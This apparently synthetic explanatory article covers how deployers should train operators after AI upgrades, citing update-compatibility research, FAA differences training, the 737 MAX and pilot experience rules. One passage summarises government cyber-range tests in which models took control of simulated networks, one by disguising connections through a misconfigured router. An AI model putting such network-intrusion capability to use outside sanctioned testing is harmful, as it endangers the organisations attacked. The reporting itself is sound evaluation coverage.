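# Training and onboarding operators when an AI system becomes much more capable

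## What changes for operators when an AI system becomes much more capable

Operator training for AI systems prepares people to direct a system, supervise it or act on its output. It resembles training pilots on a new aircraft or nurses on a new infusion pump, but developers replace AI systems far more often, and the new system may do things the old one could not. Operators bring habits from the old system to the new one. Some of these habits still work, but others lead them to check the wrong things or stop checking too early. Few researchers have directly studied large increases in capability, so much of the evidence comes from smaller AI updates and from aviation, medicine and the military.

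### Basic terms

An accounting firm might use an AI system to read suppliers' invoices and propose ledger entries. The firm is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use and is responsible for the people who run it. A bookkeeper who reviews the proposed entries is an *operator*. The term also covers ordinary users, such as a person who asks a chatbot about a tax form. *Onboarding* is everything the firm does between giving the bookkeeper the system and letting her work with it unsupervised, such as giving a demonstration and then having a colleague check her approvals for a week.

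After a few months the bookkeeper has a *mental model* of the system, a set of working beliefs about when it is right, when it is wrong and what it will do. She might believe, for example, that it reads typed invoices well and handwritten ones badly. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) give an example of a harmful false belief in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal. A programmer may think that an AI coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's ".gitignore" list, which tells version-control software what to leave out. The agent can read them, so the programmer may send sensitive data to an outside company without noticing. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues also complain that researchers study mental models with interviews, drawings, comprehension scales and prediction tests, which rest on different assumptions and so produce results that are hard to compare.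 Deployers therefore have no agreed test for finding out what their operators believe.

The *error boundary* is the line between the inputs an AI system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. In the accounting firm, it falls roughly between typed and handwritten invoices. An operator who knows this boundary can practise *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A bookkeeper does this by approving the typed invoices and opening every handwritten one. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny. For example, after four hundred correct entries in a row, a bookkeeper might approve a handwritten invoice without opening it.

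A *capability jump* is a change of system large enough that experience with the old one no longer predicts what the new one can do or where it fails. Suppose a bookkeeper's firm moves to a system that reads handwriting, writes to suppliers about discrepancies and books payments itself. What she learned about the old system's trouble with handwriting no longer applies, and she doesn't yet know what to expect from the letters. Because the definition depends on the operator's experience rather than a test score, a modest gain in measured ability can be a jump for one firm, while a large gain can pass almost unnoticed in another.

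### Errors move to new places

A better AI system can lead to worse work if its operator keeps checking only for the old system's mistakes. In an invented example, the old system gets 90 out of 100 kinds of invoice right. The bookkeeper knows the other ten and always checks them, so no mistake reaches the ledger. The new system gets 95 right, but only two of its five failures are among the old ten. The bookkeeper still checks only those ten, so she catches two errors and misses three. The system's accuracy has risen from 90 to 95 per cent, but the accuracy of the books has fallen from 100 to 97 per cent. In experiments where people worked with simulated AI advice, an update that improved the AI could likewise make the human and the AI together perform worse.

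The bookkeeper cannot easily predict which tasks the system will now get wrong by asking herself what a person would find hard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find difficult.

An AI system can become more capable overall without improving at every use. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi judged it more intelligent than earlier models but a step back on "many forms of usefulness", and kept using mostly an older model from Anthropic, a rival developer. This is one experienced user's impression and is not based on measurement.

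Operators' written instructions go out of date, as do their beliefs about the system. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the launch advice for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model of June 2026. According to that advice, prompts written for earlier models were often too prescriptive for the new one, and users should review them and consider removing them. An operator who has spent a year refining a long prompt may find that it now makes the results worse.

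### The system does more before anyone looks

An ordinary chatbot returns text, which has no effect until a person uses it. Agents, or AI systems that carry out a series of steps themselves, increasingly act for their users across files, applications and the web, as Sanchez and colleagues observe. This moves the operator's check from before the action to after it. A bookkeeper who used to see each entry before it reached the ledger may now first see a payment after the letter has gone out and the money has left the account.

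In a December 2026 security test, AISI told GPT-6.2 Astra to gain administrative control of the research section of a simulated company network, and gave it no further guidance. The median run lasted 15.4 hours without human help and used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The work also departed from the testers' plan, because a misconfigured router let the model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test shows how long a model can now work from one instruction, but not how the product behaves in an office, because AISI ran it with the model's safeguards off.

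People who have not followed a task find it difficult to take over partway through. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, warns in *AI Guardrails for Human Use* that automation and AI make people less aware of the situation, so they perform worse when they have to take over. This is a summary for high-consequence systems, and the society gives no data with it. If it is right, a deployer cannot count on operators to intervene as a safeguard without testing whether they can do so successfully.

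### The output becomes harder to check

An operator can often spot the mistakes of a system weaker than herself at a glance. A more capable system produces longer work, some of which she could not have done herself. As an extreme example, thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used its Claude models to cut a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, so nobody has to read all of it. Most office work has no such verifier, so an unusually long legal memorandum or market analysis still needs a reader who can judge it.

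People miss errors even where checking is easy. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter under time pressure. They planted spelling and grammar mistakes in the assistant's suggestions because such mistakes are clear and simple to fix. Before the task, each participant watched one of two randomly assigned videos. One explained how to use the assistant, and the other also explained how it works. The researchers expected the fuller explanation to make people more careful. Those who saw it understood the system better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept a higher share of the flawed suggestions and handed in letters with more grammatical errors.

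The result is direct evidence about AI users, but it deserves some caution because it comes from one small task that involved no upgrade, and the eight-person pilot found the opposite. In the pilot, 11 per cent of the suggestions accepted by people with the fuller explanation contained errors, against 22 per cent for the rest. Rismani and colleagues also cite earlier work on driving, in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than those who knew only its controls. A reasonable reading is that operators do not learn where a system fails just from being told how it works, and that the explanation may make them overconfident.

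### How large the jumps are, and how often they come

AISI runs successive AI models through the same simulated attacks on computer networks, which makes a single jump in capability unusually easy to see. One of these simulations, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published that April, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

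For someone supervising the system, the change is larger than an average of six more steps suggests, because the older model always stopped partway and the newer one sometimes finished. A later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second exercise that the earlier version had failed to complete. AISI concluded that a notable jump can happen without a new release. The models also got further when testers allowed them more tokens, so a deployer can change what its operators face by raising the token budget.

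AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the newest results, from December 2026.

| Model | Exercise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average; never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 22 steps on average; finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
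| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | never finished |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | finished in every completed run; median 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | finished in 12 of 12 attempts; median 15.4 hours |

The institute spent five months preparing the cybersecurity test Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Its staff had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. (The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run.) If professional evaluators can misjudge what the next model will be able to do, a bookkeeper relying on memory of the last one is unlikely to do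 better.

These exercises test AI systems alone, in one field, and provide no direct evidence about operators. They are also easier than real attacks. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the later result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

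The top-ranked AI model has changed more often since early 2024, according to a capabilities index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 new leaders. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and none stayed there longer than 98 days.

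Many of those changes were too small to matter to an operator. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, even one within the margin of error. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and GPT-5 Pro passed it two months later with 150.5. But small increases add up, and by April 2026 the leading score had reached 161.3, with GPT-5.5 Pro. A deployer that skips several releases to spare its staff the disruption will face all the accumulated changes at once when it upgrades.

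Releases have continued since Epoch AI's count ended. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released between 9 and 18 November 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon that month on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis.

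A course built around one model may therefore be out of date within months. How soon depends on the deployer, which need not adopt each new leading model. Anthropic has committed not to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, so a firm that stays with it can keep its teaching material for about a year. A firm whose supplier switches models behind the same product name cannot control when its material goes out of date. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to regard cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reports. It seems sensible to similarly set an expiry date for the model-specific part of a course, and to keep it separate from lessons that will still apply when the model changes, such as how to test a claim against its source.

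### Training, access rules and procedures

Besides training operators, a deployer can prepare for a jump in capability by setting access rules and procedures. *Training* concerns what operators know, *access rules* determine who may operate the system, and *procedures* specify what must happen each time someone does.

Developers already restrict which organisations can use some models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and according to TecAdmin, Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass its verification programmes or use it through a security product for business customers. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. The deployer still decides which employees may run the model alone, and after how much practice.

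An upgrade can break written procedures on the first day, even if every operator knows the new model's strengths. Fable 5.2, for example, always reasons before it answers, and users cannot turn this off. It also returns an error if a program forces it to use a particular tool. Procedures that rely on turning off reasoning or forcing a tool therefore stop working.

When something goes wrong, it matters whether the cause was a gap in training, supervision or approval rules, because more training would fix only the first. Suppose an accounting firm's new AI system pays a fraudulent invoice. The bookkeeper may not have known that the system could make payments, which is a gap in training. She may have known, but the firm let her run it alone in her first week. Or she may have been experienced and well trained, but no rule required a second person to approve large payments.

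## Deciding how much retraining an upgrade needs

Some upgrades need only a short notice, while others need training as long as a beginner's. A deployer has to decide which before its operators start work on the new system. The amount of retraining depends on how far the new system departs from what operators expect, so the supplier's benchmark scores are little help. The deployer can measure this gap by running both systems on the same cases and seeing where the answers differ. It can also give the new system to people who know only the old one and watch how well they do. AI researchers have studied the first method, and aviation regulators use the second.

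### Counting the new errors

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example of an upgrade that makes errors on different cases. Over a year, a doctor has learned to trust an AI system's predictions about which elderly patients will soon return to hospital. A more accurate version then replaces it but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor does not know this.

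The researchers define an update as compatible with a user's mental model if, wherever the user trusts the AI and the old model recommended the right action, the new model also recommends a right action. Because a developer with thousands of users cannot track what each of them believes, the researchers add a stricter version, in which the new model must be right everywhere the old one was. An update that meets this standard is compatible with any user's mental model.

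Few updates meet that standard completely, so the *compatibility score* measures how close an update comes:

compatibility score = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model got right

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors, and a score of 0 means the new model fails on everything the old one got right.

A model can become much more accurate and still score badly on compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of simple models to predict whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would fail to repay or a hospital patient would die. In each pair, the old model learned from 200 examples and the new one from 5,000. The new model predicted better in every pair, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a model of hospital deaths, where the new version got wrong 60 per cent of the cases the old one had got right.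 The models were small and the old ones had very little data, so these figures do not show how compatible today's large language models are with their predecessors.

The cause lies in how developers train models. Ordinary training penalises every error by the same rule and takes no account of the previous version. Bansal and colleagues propose adding a second penalty:

total penalty = L + λ × D

Here L is the ordinary penalty for errors. D, which the researchers call dissonance, is the same penalty counted again, but only on examples the old model got right. The developer chooses λ, the weight on these new errors. If λ is 0, training proceeds as usual. If λ is 1, an error on a case the old model got right is penalized twice as heavily as the same error elsewhere. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's predictions. Imitating all of them risks copying the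 old mistakes, so in another variant the new model imitates only the correct ones.

In the team's tests, developers could at first gain compatibility without losing much accuracy, but beyond a certain point they had to give up more. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a blog post by members of the team, adds that a more compatible update reduces the effort of retraining users. If compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, the developer has to explain to users how the model has changed.

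Most deployers buy their models and cannot alter the training, but they can measure the score. An accounting firm could run both systems on last quarter's invoices, whose correct ledger entries it already knows. It should then look at the new errors, because the score does not show whether an operator could learn to recognise them. Thirty errors that all fall on one supplier's invoices are easier to teach than thirty with nothing in common. Bansal and colleagues found that people learn more easily when an AI is likely to be wrong if its errors depend on few features and occur consistently.

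The score covers only tasks that both systems perform, which is a more serious limit when the upgrade is a capability jump. If the new system also writes to suppliers and makes payments, the firm has no old results to compare for those tasks, and it can't use a score of 1 on invoices to judge the payments.

### Changing the assistant halfway through a game

Bansal and colleagues built a web game, CAJA, to see how updates affect people, and hired players through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Players on an imaginary assembly line labelled box-like objects as defective or not, and an AI assistant named Marvin suggested a label for each one. The player could accept the suggestion or choose to "compute", which stood for doing the task herself and always gave the right answer.

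A player earned $0.04 for accepting a right suggestion, lost $0.16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for computing. Marvin was initially right 80 per cent of the time, so a player who accepted every suggestion would break even on average. To make money, players had to learn when Marvin was wrong. The researchers assigned the true labels at random so that nobody could become skilled at the task itself, but Marvin's errors followed a visible pattern, such as failing on every blue square.

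Each player saw 150 objects. At the 75th, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent, in one of three ways:

- The error pattern stayed the same.
- The new errors all fell inside the old pattern. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, he might now fail only on small blue squares.
- The pattern changed so that Marvin failed on some objects he used to get right.

Compatible updates raised players' scores. After the incompatible update, players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern. Their scores fell at first and then settled again.

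This is direct evidence about AI updates, but the update was small and the players were not professionals working in their own field. The game also made relearning unusually easy because players saw the result of every decision immediately. The doctor in the earlier example would wait weeks to learn whether a patient came back, and a bookkeeper may not hear about a wrong entry until the annual audit. Poor performance could therefore last much longer in real work.

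### What old habits cost

We can use the game's payoffs to estimate what retraining is worth. Suppose the bookkeeper earns $0.04 for each correct entry she accepts, loses $0.16 for each wrong one, and earns nothing for entries she makes herself. The old system is right on 900 of 1,000 invoices. The new one is right on 950, including 870 of the old system's 900. The compatibility score is 870 ÷ 900, or 0.967.

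| The bookkeeper's approach | Right entries accepted | Wrong entries accepted | Entries made herself | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, knows where it fails | 900 | 0 | 100 | $36.00 |
| New system, unchanged habits | 870 | 30 | 100 | $30.00 |
| New system, accepts everything | 950 | 50 | 0 | $30.00 |
| New system, knows only its new errors | 870 | 0 | 130 | $34.80 |
| New system, knows exactly where it fails | 950 | 0 | 50 | $38.00 |

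With unchanged habits she loses $6 even though the system has improved, and her year of experience earns her no more than blindly accepting every reading would. Each new error costs her 20 cents because she loses the 4 cents she used to earn on that invoice and pays a 16-cent penalty. She also gains nothing from the 80 invoices that only the new system reads correctly, because she still does those herself. Under these payoffs, an operator who does not change her habits can at best earn the same after an upgrade as before, which happens if the compatibility score is 1.

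Warning the operator about the new errors brings $4.80 of the $8 she would gain from full retraining. The other $3.20 comes from learning what she no longer needs to do herself. A course that covers only the new errors therefore raises her earnings from $30 to $34.80, which is still less than she earned on the old system.

A firm can use the same figures to decide whether to upgrade at all. Suppose retraining takes $40 of the bookkeeper's time and she handles 500 invoices a week. If the firm has already upgraded, retraining gains $8 per 1,000 invoices and pays for itself in ten weeks. But compared with keeping the old system, upgrading and retraining together gain only $2 per 1,000 invoices, so the firm needs 40 weeks to recover the cost. If it upgrades again before then, it may never recover the full $40. This favours skipping minor releases, although the firm will face a larger change later.

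Real payoffs are more complicated than those in the table. Doing an entry by hand takes time, so the newly correct cases are worth more than they are here, and a wrong payment may cost thousands of times more than a misspelt supplier's name. A deployer can use its own costs in the table. If some errors are far more expensive than others, it should count the expensive ones separately, because a high average score can hide them.

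### Updates that operators do not notice

In the cases so far, the deployer knew that the system had changed. Operators often don't know, or know only that there is a new version. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, examine what happens when a user cannot tell why an updated system now answers the same input differently. They make a philosophical argument and propose a procedure, which they have not tested on users.

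They illustrate the problem with an imaginary system that helps emergency doctors treat strokes. It reads brain scans and patient details, then recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre or monitoring them. Doctors have minutes to act and rely on months of experience with its recommendations. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images slightly, so the supplier retrains the model on recent cases. Its overall performance improves a little, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases change category more often.

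A supplier that wants to be open can still fail to inform the doctors. Perhaps nobody recorded what changed, or the record is in technical files that doctors have no time to open during an emergency, or it reaches them in terms they cannot use. Announcing every change does not solve this, because people who receive a notice for every minor adjustment will miss the important ones.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold for deciding when to tell users about an update. The supplier chooses several measures of how the system behaves and records their values when the hospital starts using it. After each update, the supplier records the values again and adds up the changes, or combines them in another way that suits the setting. If the result exceeds the threshold, the supplier tells users about the update. Ferrario and Hatherley set the threshold below the point at which a change would trigger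 a new assessment under the EU AI Act, so that it includes updates that are legally acceptable but still disrupt users' habits.

For example, suppose the supplier tracks the share of recommendations that prove correct and the share of patients over 75 whom the system recommends for transfer. After an update, the first rises from 0.92 to 0.93 and the second from 0.30 to 0.38. The changes add up to 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09, so with a threshold of 0.05 the supplier must tell the doctors. If it had tracked only overall correctness, the change would have been 0.01 and it would not have had to tell them. The threshold works only if the supplier measures the groups of cases in which operators have learned to trust the system.

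Measuring from the starting point also catches gradual change. If the supplier compared each version only with the one before, five updates of 0.02 each would pass unnoticed, even though together they exceed the threshold. However, operators do not all start at the same time. It would make sense to reset the starting point after staff retrain, and to brief a doctor returning from six months' leave on everything that changed while she was away.

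Under the proposal, the doctor sees a short banner on the triage screen that gives the date of the update and warns that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. One click opens a summary of which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction. Managers responsible for risk receive a fuller summary, and auditors receive the complete record with the test results.

Ferrario and Hatherley also want recipients to acknowledge the notice. In their example, four days after the update, a junior doctor wrongly keeps a patient under observation, and the patient gets worse. The supplier can prove that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can prove that the doctor knew about the change. An acknowledgement would fill that gap in the record, but a doctor can acknowledge a notice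 without understanding it. The deployer has to watch people use the new version to find out whether a notice is enough.

### How aviation grades the training

When a manufacturer changes an aircraft, experienced pilots may need anything from a new page in the manual to a full course. *Differences training* covers only how the new version differs from the one they already fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grades this training from A to E. Its current guidance, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), defines the levels as follows.

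| Level | Minimum training | Check afterwards | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Self-study, such as a bulletin or revised manual page | None at the time | A radio panel in a different place |
| B | Taught lesson, such as a lecture, video or computer course | Check on the particular task or system | An optional new autopilot alert |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces the system | Check on the device | Optional automatic throttles for take-off |
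| D | Practice of whole flight manoeuvres in real time | Partial flight check in realistic scenarios | A speedbrake with variable positions |
| E | Full flight simulator, or the aircraft itself | Normally a full flight check | Major differences in handling |

Self-study, the lowest level of training, is enough only if the difference is obvious and easy to handle, or if forgetting the information would not reduce safety. Under US rules for airlines, differences training must match the full initial course unless the FAA finds parts of it unnecessary, so a manufacturer that wants shorter training has to justify it.

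The FAA uses tests with pilots as well as a list of technical changes. The manufacturer names an existing aircraft for comparison, lists the differences and proposes a level for each. An FAA board then tests the proposal on pilots experienced on the old aircraft but untrained on the new one. If they pass a flight check on the new aircraft, Level A or B is enough. Another test compares how the two aircraft handle. If pilots cannot fly the chosen manoeuvres acceptably without training, the new aircraft is assigned Level E and needs its own entry on their licences.

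For the levels in between, the board tests the proposed course. Pilots take it, pass a check and then fly in realistic conditions, with ordinary weather, routes and air traffic control. The FAA includes this last stage because a short check covers only a small part of what a pilot knows and can do. If the pilots fail because the course was poor, the manufacturer can revise it and test it again with different pilots.

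A deployer can copy the basic test cheaply by giving several operators of the old AI system a day's realistic work on the new one, without any training, and comparing their decisions with the known right answers. If they do well, that would support giving only a short briefing. If they do poorly, their mistakes would show where they need practice. AI operators need a wider range of test cases than pilots do, because an aircraft changes rarely and its manufacturer can list the new parts, whereas nobody can fully list the differences between two language models.

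### The Boeing 737 MAX

The grading procedure works only if the people who set the level know what has changed. For the Boeing 737 MAX, they did not. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 as the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee. Many of its future pilots already flew the previous generation, the 737 NG.

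The MAX had new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. Boeing admitted in *United States v. The Boeing Company* that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the range of speeds at which MCAS could act. The Justice Department states in its agreements with Boeing that the FAA therefore based its decision on training on incomplete and inaccurate information.

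The FAA required only computer-based training (Level B) for US pilots moving from the 737 NG to the 737 MAX, so they could qualify without a simulator session, according to Sam Chui's aviation blog post *Boeing 737 MAX Fraud* (2024). Congressional investigators found that Boeing had also concealed from pilots that the new aircraft had MCAS, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports.

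Keeping the training short helped Boeing sell the MAX, because airlines that already flew the older 737 could move their crews to the new aircraft without paying for simulator time. A Justice Department official said that Boeing's employees had chosen "the path of profit over candor", according to American Machinist's *737 MAX Fraud Charge Settled with $2.5B Deal*.

A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 and killed 157, after which regulators grounded the aircraft, as Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* recounts. In both cases a faulty sensor reading led to the nose being pushed down, and the pilots could not regain control. Boeing then made MCAS less powerful and had it use two sensors instead of one, according to Fortune's *Boeing pleads guilty to fraud in fatal 737 Max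 crashes* (2024). (A judge later rejected the plea deal in the headline.)

The redesign suggests that training was not the main fault. An aircraft that one bad sensor can push towards the ground is dangerous even when its pilots know about the software. The House investigation blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, the company's lack of openness and weak oversight by the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of those assumptions concerned how quickly pilots would respond. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, but Boeing admitted the deception about MCAS.

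Better training might still have helped, because pilots who had experienced an MCAS failure in a simulator would have had a better chance of recognising one in the air. The evidence here doesn't show whether they would have saved either flight. The case clearly shows that the decision about training was wrong, but it is weak evidence that training alone could have prevented the crashes.

An AI upgrade can create a conflict of interest in deciding how much retraining operators need. The supplier knows most about what changed and wants customers to switch easily. The manager who bought the system may want it running by the end of the month. A deployer can reduce the risk by testing the new version on its own cases and leaving the decision about training to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. It should also ask the supplier what the system can now do without being instructed to,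 since a list of improvements may leave this out.

The choice of test users also matters. Before the MAX was grounded, the airline pilots in FAA training evaluations did not necessarily represent a range of skill, according to Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA must now include pilots with varying levels of experience, from both US and foreign airlines, when it evaluates training for large passenger aircraft. If an AI deployer tests an upgrade only on the enthusiasts who asked for it, they may not represent the range of skill among its operators either.

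### Matching the training to the change

The table below is the author's synthesis of the AI research and the aviation procedure. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and deployers should adjust it to how serious errors would be in their own work. If an upgrade fits several rows, the most demanding one applies.

| Type of change | Minimum retraining | Check before unsupervised work |
|---|---|---|
| Operators will notice the change and handle it easily, or can safely forget it, such as a button in a new place | Written notice | None |
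| The system does the same tasks and gets more cases right, with no new errors found in cases that matter | Short briefing on what operators no longer need to do themselves | A few sample cases |
| The system does the same tasks but fails in cases that operators have learned to trust | Practice with feedback on both the new errors and the new successes | Test on a mix of familiar and changed cases |
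| The system takes new actions itself, or its output is much longer or harder to check | Practice on whole tasks in a safe copy of the workplace, including how to stop the system and undo its actions | Observed work on realistic tasks |
| Experience with the old system no longer predicts what the new one will do, or experienced operators do badly in an untrained trial | Full onboarding, as for a new system | The same assessment that a new operator takes |
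| The deployer does not know what changed and cannot test it | Full onboarding, or a delay until it can test | The same assessment that a new operator takes |
| The system can cause serious harm before an operator could notice and stop it | Training is not enough: change the design, limit what the system may do or keep the old version | Test of the new safeguard before anyone uses the system |

The firm can use the compatibility score and the supplier's description of the update to choose a row, then run the untrained trial to check that choice. If operators do better than expected, it can shorten the course. The content of the lessons depends on which errors the trial reveals.

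Suppose the accounting firm's new system reads invoices with a compatibility score of 0.967. On that evidence alone, the bookkeeper needs practice on the 30 invoices in every 1,000 that the system now gets wrong. But the system also writes to suppliers, so she needs to practice whole tasks and learn how to correct a letter after it has been sent. If the system can also make large payments that the bank cannot recall, the firm should require approval before each one, however well she does in training.

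## Setting minimum experience and supervising first use

A bookkeeper who has finished a course on a new AI system may not be ready to run it alone. A *minimum-experience rule* sets the hours, cases or seniority she needs first. There is little evidence on such rules for AI, and most of it comes from company practice and usage data. The best-documented examples come from aviation, where the FAA introduced special rules for two kinds of aircraft after many accidents. Accidents declined afterwards, but training and equipment also changed, so it is unclear how much the required hours contributed.

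### What the rule can count

Hours are easy to record but a poor measure of practice with an agent. An operator who supervised the median 15.4-hour run in AISI's December 2026 test would log two working days of experience after giving one instruction.

A firm could set the supervised period by number of cases instead, such as the bookkeeper's first 50 invoices on the new system. In the earlier example, the new system failed on 30 of every 1,000 invoices that she had learned to trust. If the 50 invoices are selected at random, she has about a 22 per cent chance (0.97^50) of finishing the supervised period without seeing one of these failures. With 100 invoices, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The firm can save time by planting known failures among the first 50.

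A test measures skill more directly, if it is long enough. Suppose the firm plants ten wrong entries in a practice batch and passes anyone who catches at least nine. A bookkeeper who normally catches 70 per cent of errors would still pass about 15 per cent of the time. If the firm plants 20 errors and requires 18, her chance falls to about 4 per cent. A bookkeeper who catches 95 per cent of errors would pass either test more than nine times in ten.

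Seniority is the easiest requirement to check, because personnel records show it. But someone with 20 years in accounting may be excellent at spotting a suspicious invoice and still know nothing about the new system. Requiring seniority makes more sense for people who approve their colleagues' work, since they have to judge the ledger entry itself.

The firm must also decide whether experience on other AI systems counts, and whether permission to work alone expires after an upgrade. The two aviation rules differ on these questions.

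### Two rules for pilots

The Robinson R-22 is a two-seat helicopter that flying schools often use because it is cheap to run. The four-seat R-44 handles similarly. In March 1995 the FAA issued an emergency rule for both, Special Federal Aviation Regulation (SFAR) No. 73. The agency had reviewed 30 fatal accidents since 1982 in which the main rotor struck the helicopter's body. In 23 of them, according to the FAA's *Robinson R-22/R-44 Special Training and Experience Requirements* (1995), the pilot had fewer than 200 hours in helicopters or fewer than 50 in that Robinson model.

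The FAA saw a clear relationship between inexperience and these accidents. However, it did not report inexperienced pilots' share of all Robinson flying, which may also have been high because the helicopter was popular with flying schools. Without that figure, the 23 accidents are not enough to determine how much inexperience raised the risk.

The second aircraft, the Mitsubishi MU-2B, is a fast aeroplane with two turboprop engines. It rolls by raising panels on top of the wings, whereas most similar aeroplanes use hinged flaps called ailerons. According to the trade magazine AIN (2010), a private pilot with a general multi-engine licence could once legally fly the MU-2B without any training on it.

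*Saving The MU-2*, in Aviation Safety, recounts that an FAA official warned owners in 2005 that control techniques from other twin turboprops "do not necessarily transfer" to the MU-2. For example, an MU-2 pilot flying on one engine should raise the landing gear but leave the flaps out, because they add so much lift. A pilot who relies on habits from another aeroplane may get this wrong. Similarly, a bookkeeper may keep checking a new system the way they checked the old one.

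The FAA published SFAR 108 for the MU-2 in February 2008 and gave pilots a year to comply. The table compares the two rules as first issued.

| Requirement | Robinson R-22 and R-44 (SFAR 73) | Mitsubishi MU-2B (SFAR 108) |
|---|---|---|
| General experience | 200 hours in helicopters, unless the pilot qualifies through lessons | 100 hours in command of multi-engine aeroplanes |
| Experience on the aircraft | 50 of those 200 hours in the same model | None at first, but 50 hours in the past two years or 500 in total shorten the course |
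| Training | Instruction on the hazards for everyone; 10 hours of flying lessons in the model for pilots without the hours above | 20 hours on the ground and 12 of flight training, or 12 and 8 for experienced MU-2 pilots |
| Proof of skill | Instructor's sign-off for pilots who qualify through lessons | Final check and instructor's sign-off for everyone |
| Refresher | Yearly flight review for pilots without the required hours | 8 hours on the ground and 4 to 6 of flight training every year for everyone |

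Critics of the MU-2 rule wanted the FAA to drop fixed hours and train each pilot until proficient, because any fixed number would be too high for some pilots and too low for others. The FAA kept the fixed hours, so each pilot must complete them and then pass the final check. It argues in *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 108* (2008) that the course also teaches procedures and good practice, which take time to cover. The FAA had chosen the number of hours by giving the course to a cross-section of MU-2 pilots and recording how long they took to become proficient. A deployer could set its own minimum in the same way.

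The FAA also refused to exempt pilots who had completed older training. It had reviewed 23 approved MU-2 courses and found little consistency between them. Many taught techniques that contradicted the aircraft's manual. Operators who taught themselves to use an AI system may have learned equally inconsistent methods, so a deployer should test these operators before excusing them from a course.

### What happened to the accident rates

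The FAA gives no accident rate per flight hour for the years before SFAR 73. A blog post, Disciples of Flight's *SFAR 73*, puts the R-22's rate in 1982 at 6 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, but that was 13 years before the rule. The FAA's *Robinson R-22/R-44 Special Training and Experience Requirements* (2009) gives rates for 2007, but these include non-fatal accidents, so they cannot be compared with the blog's figure.

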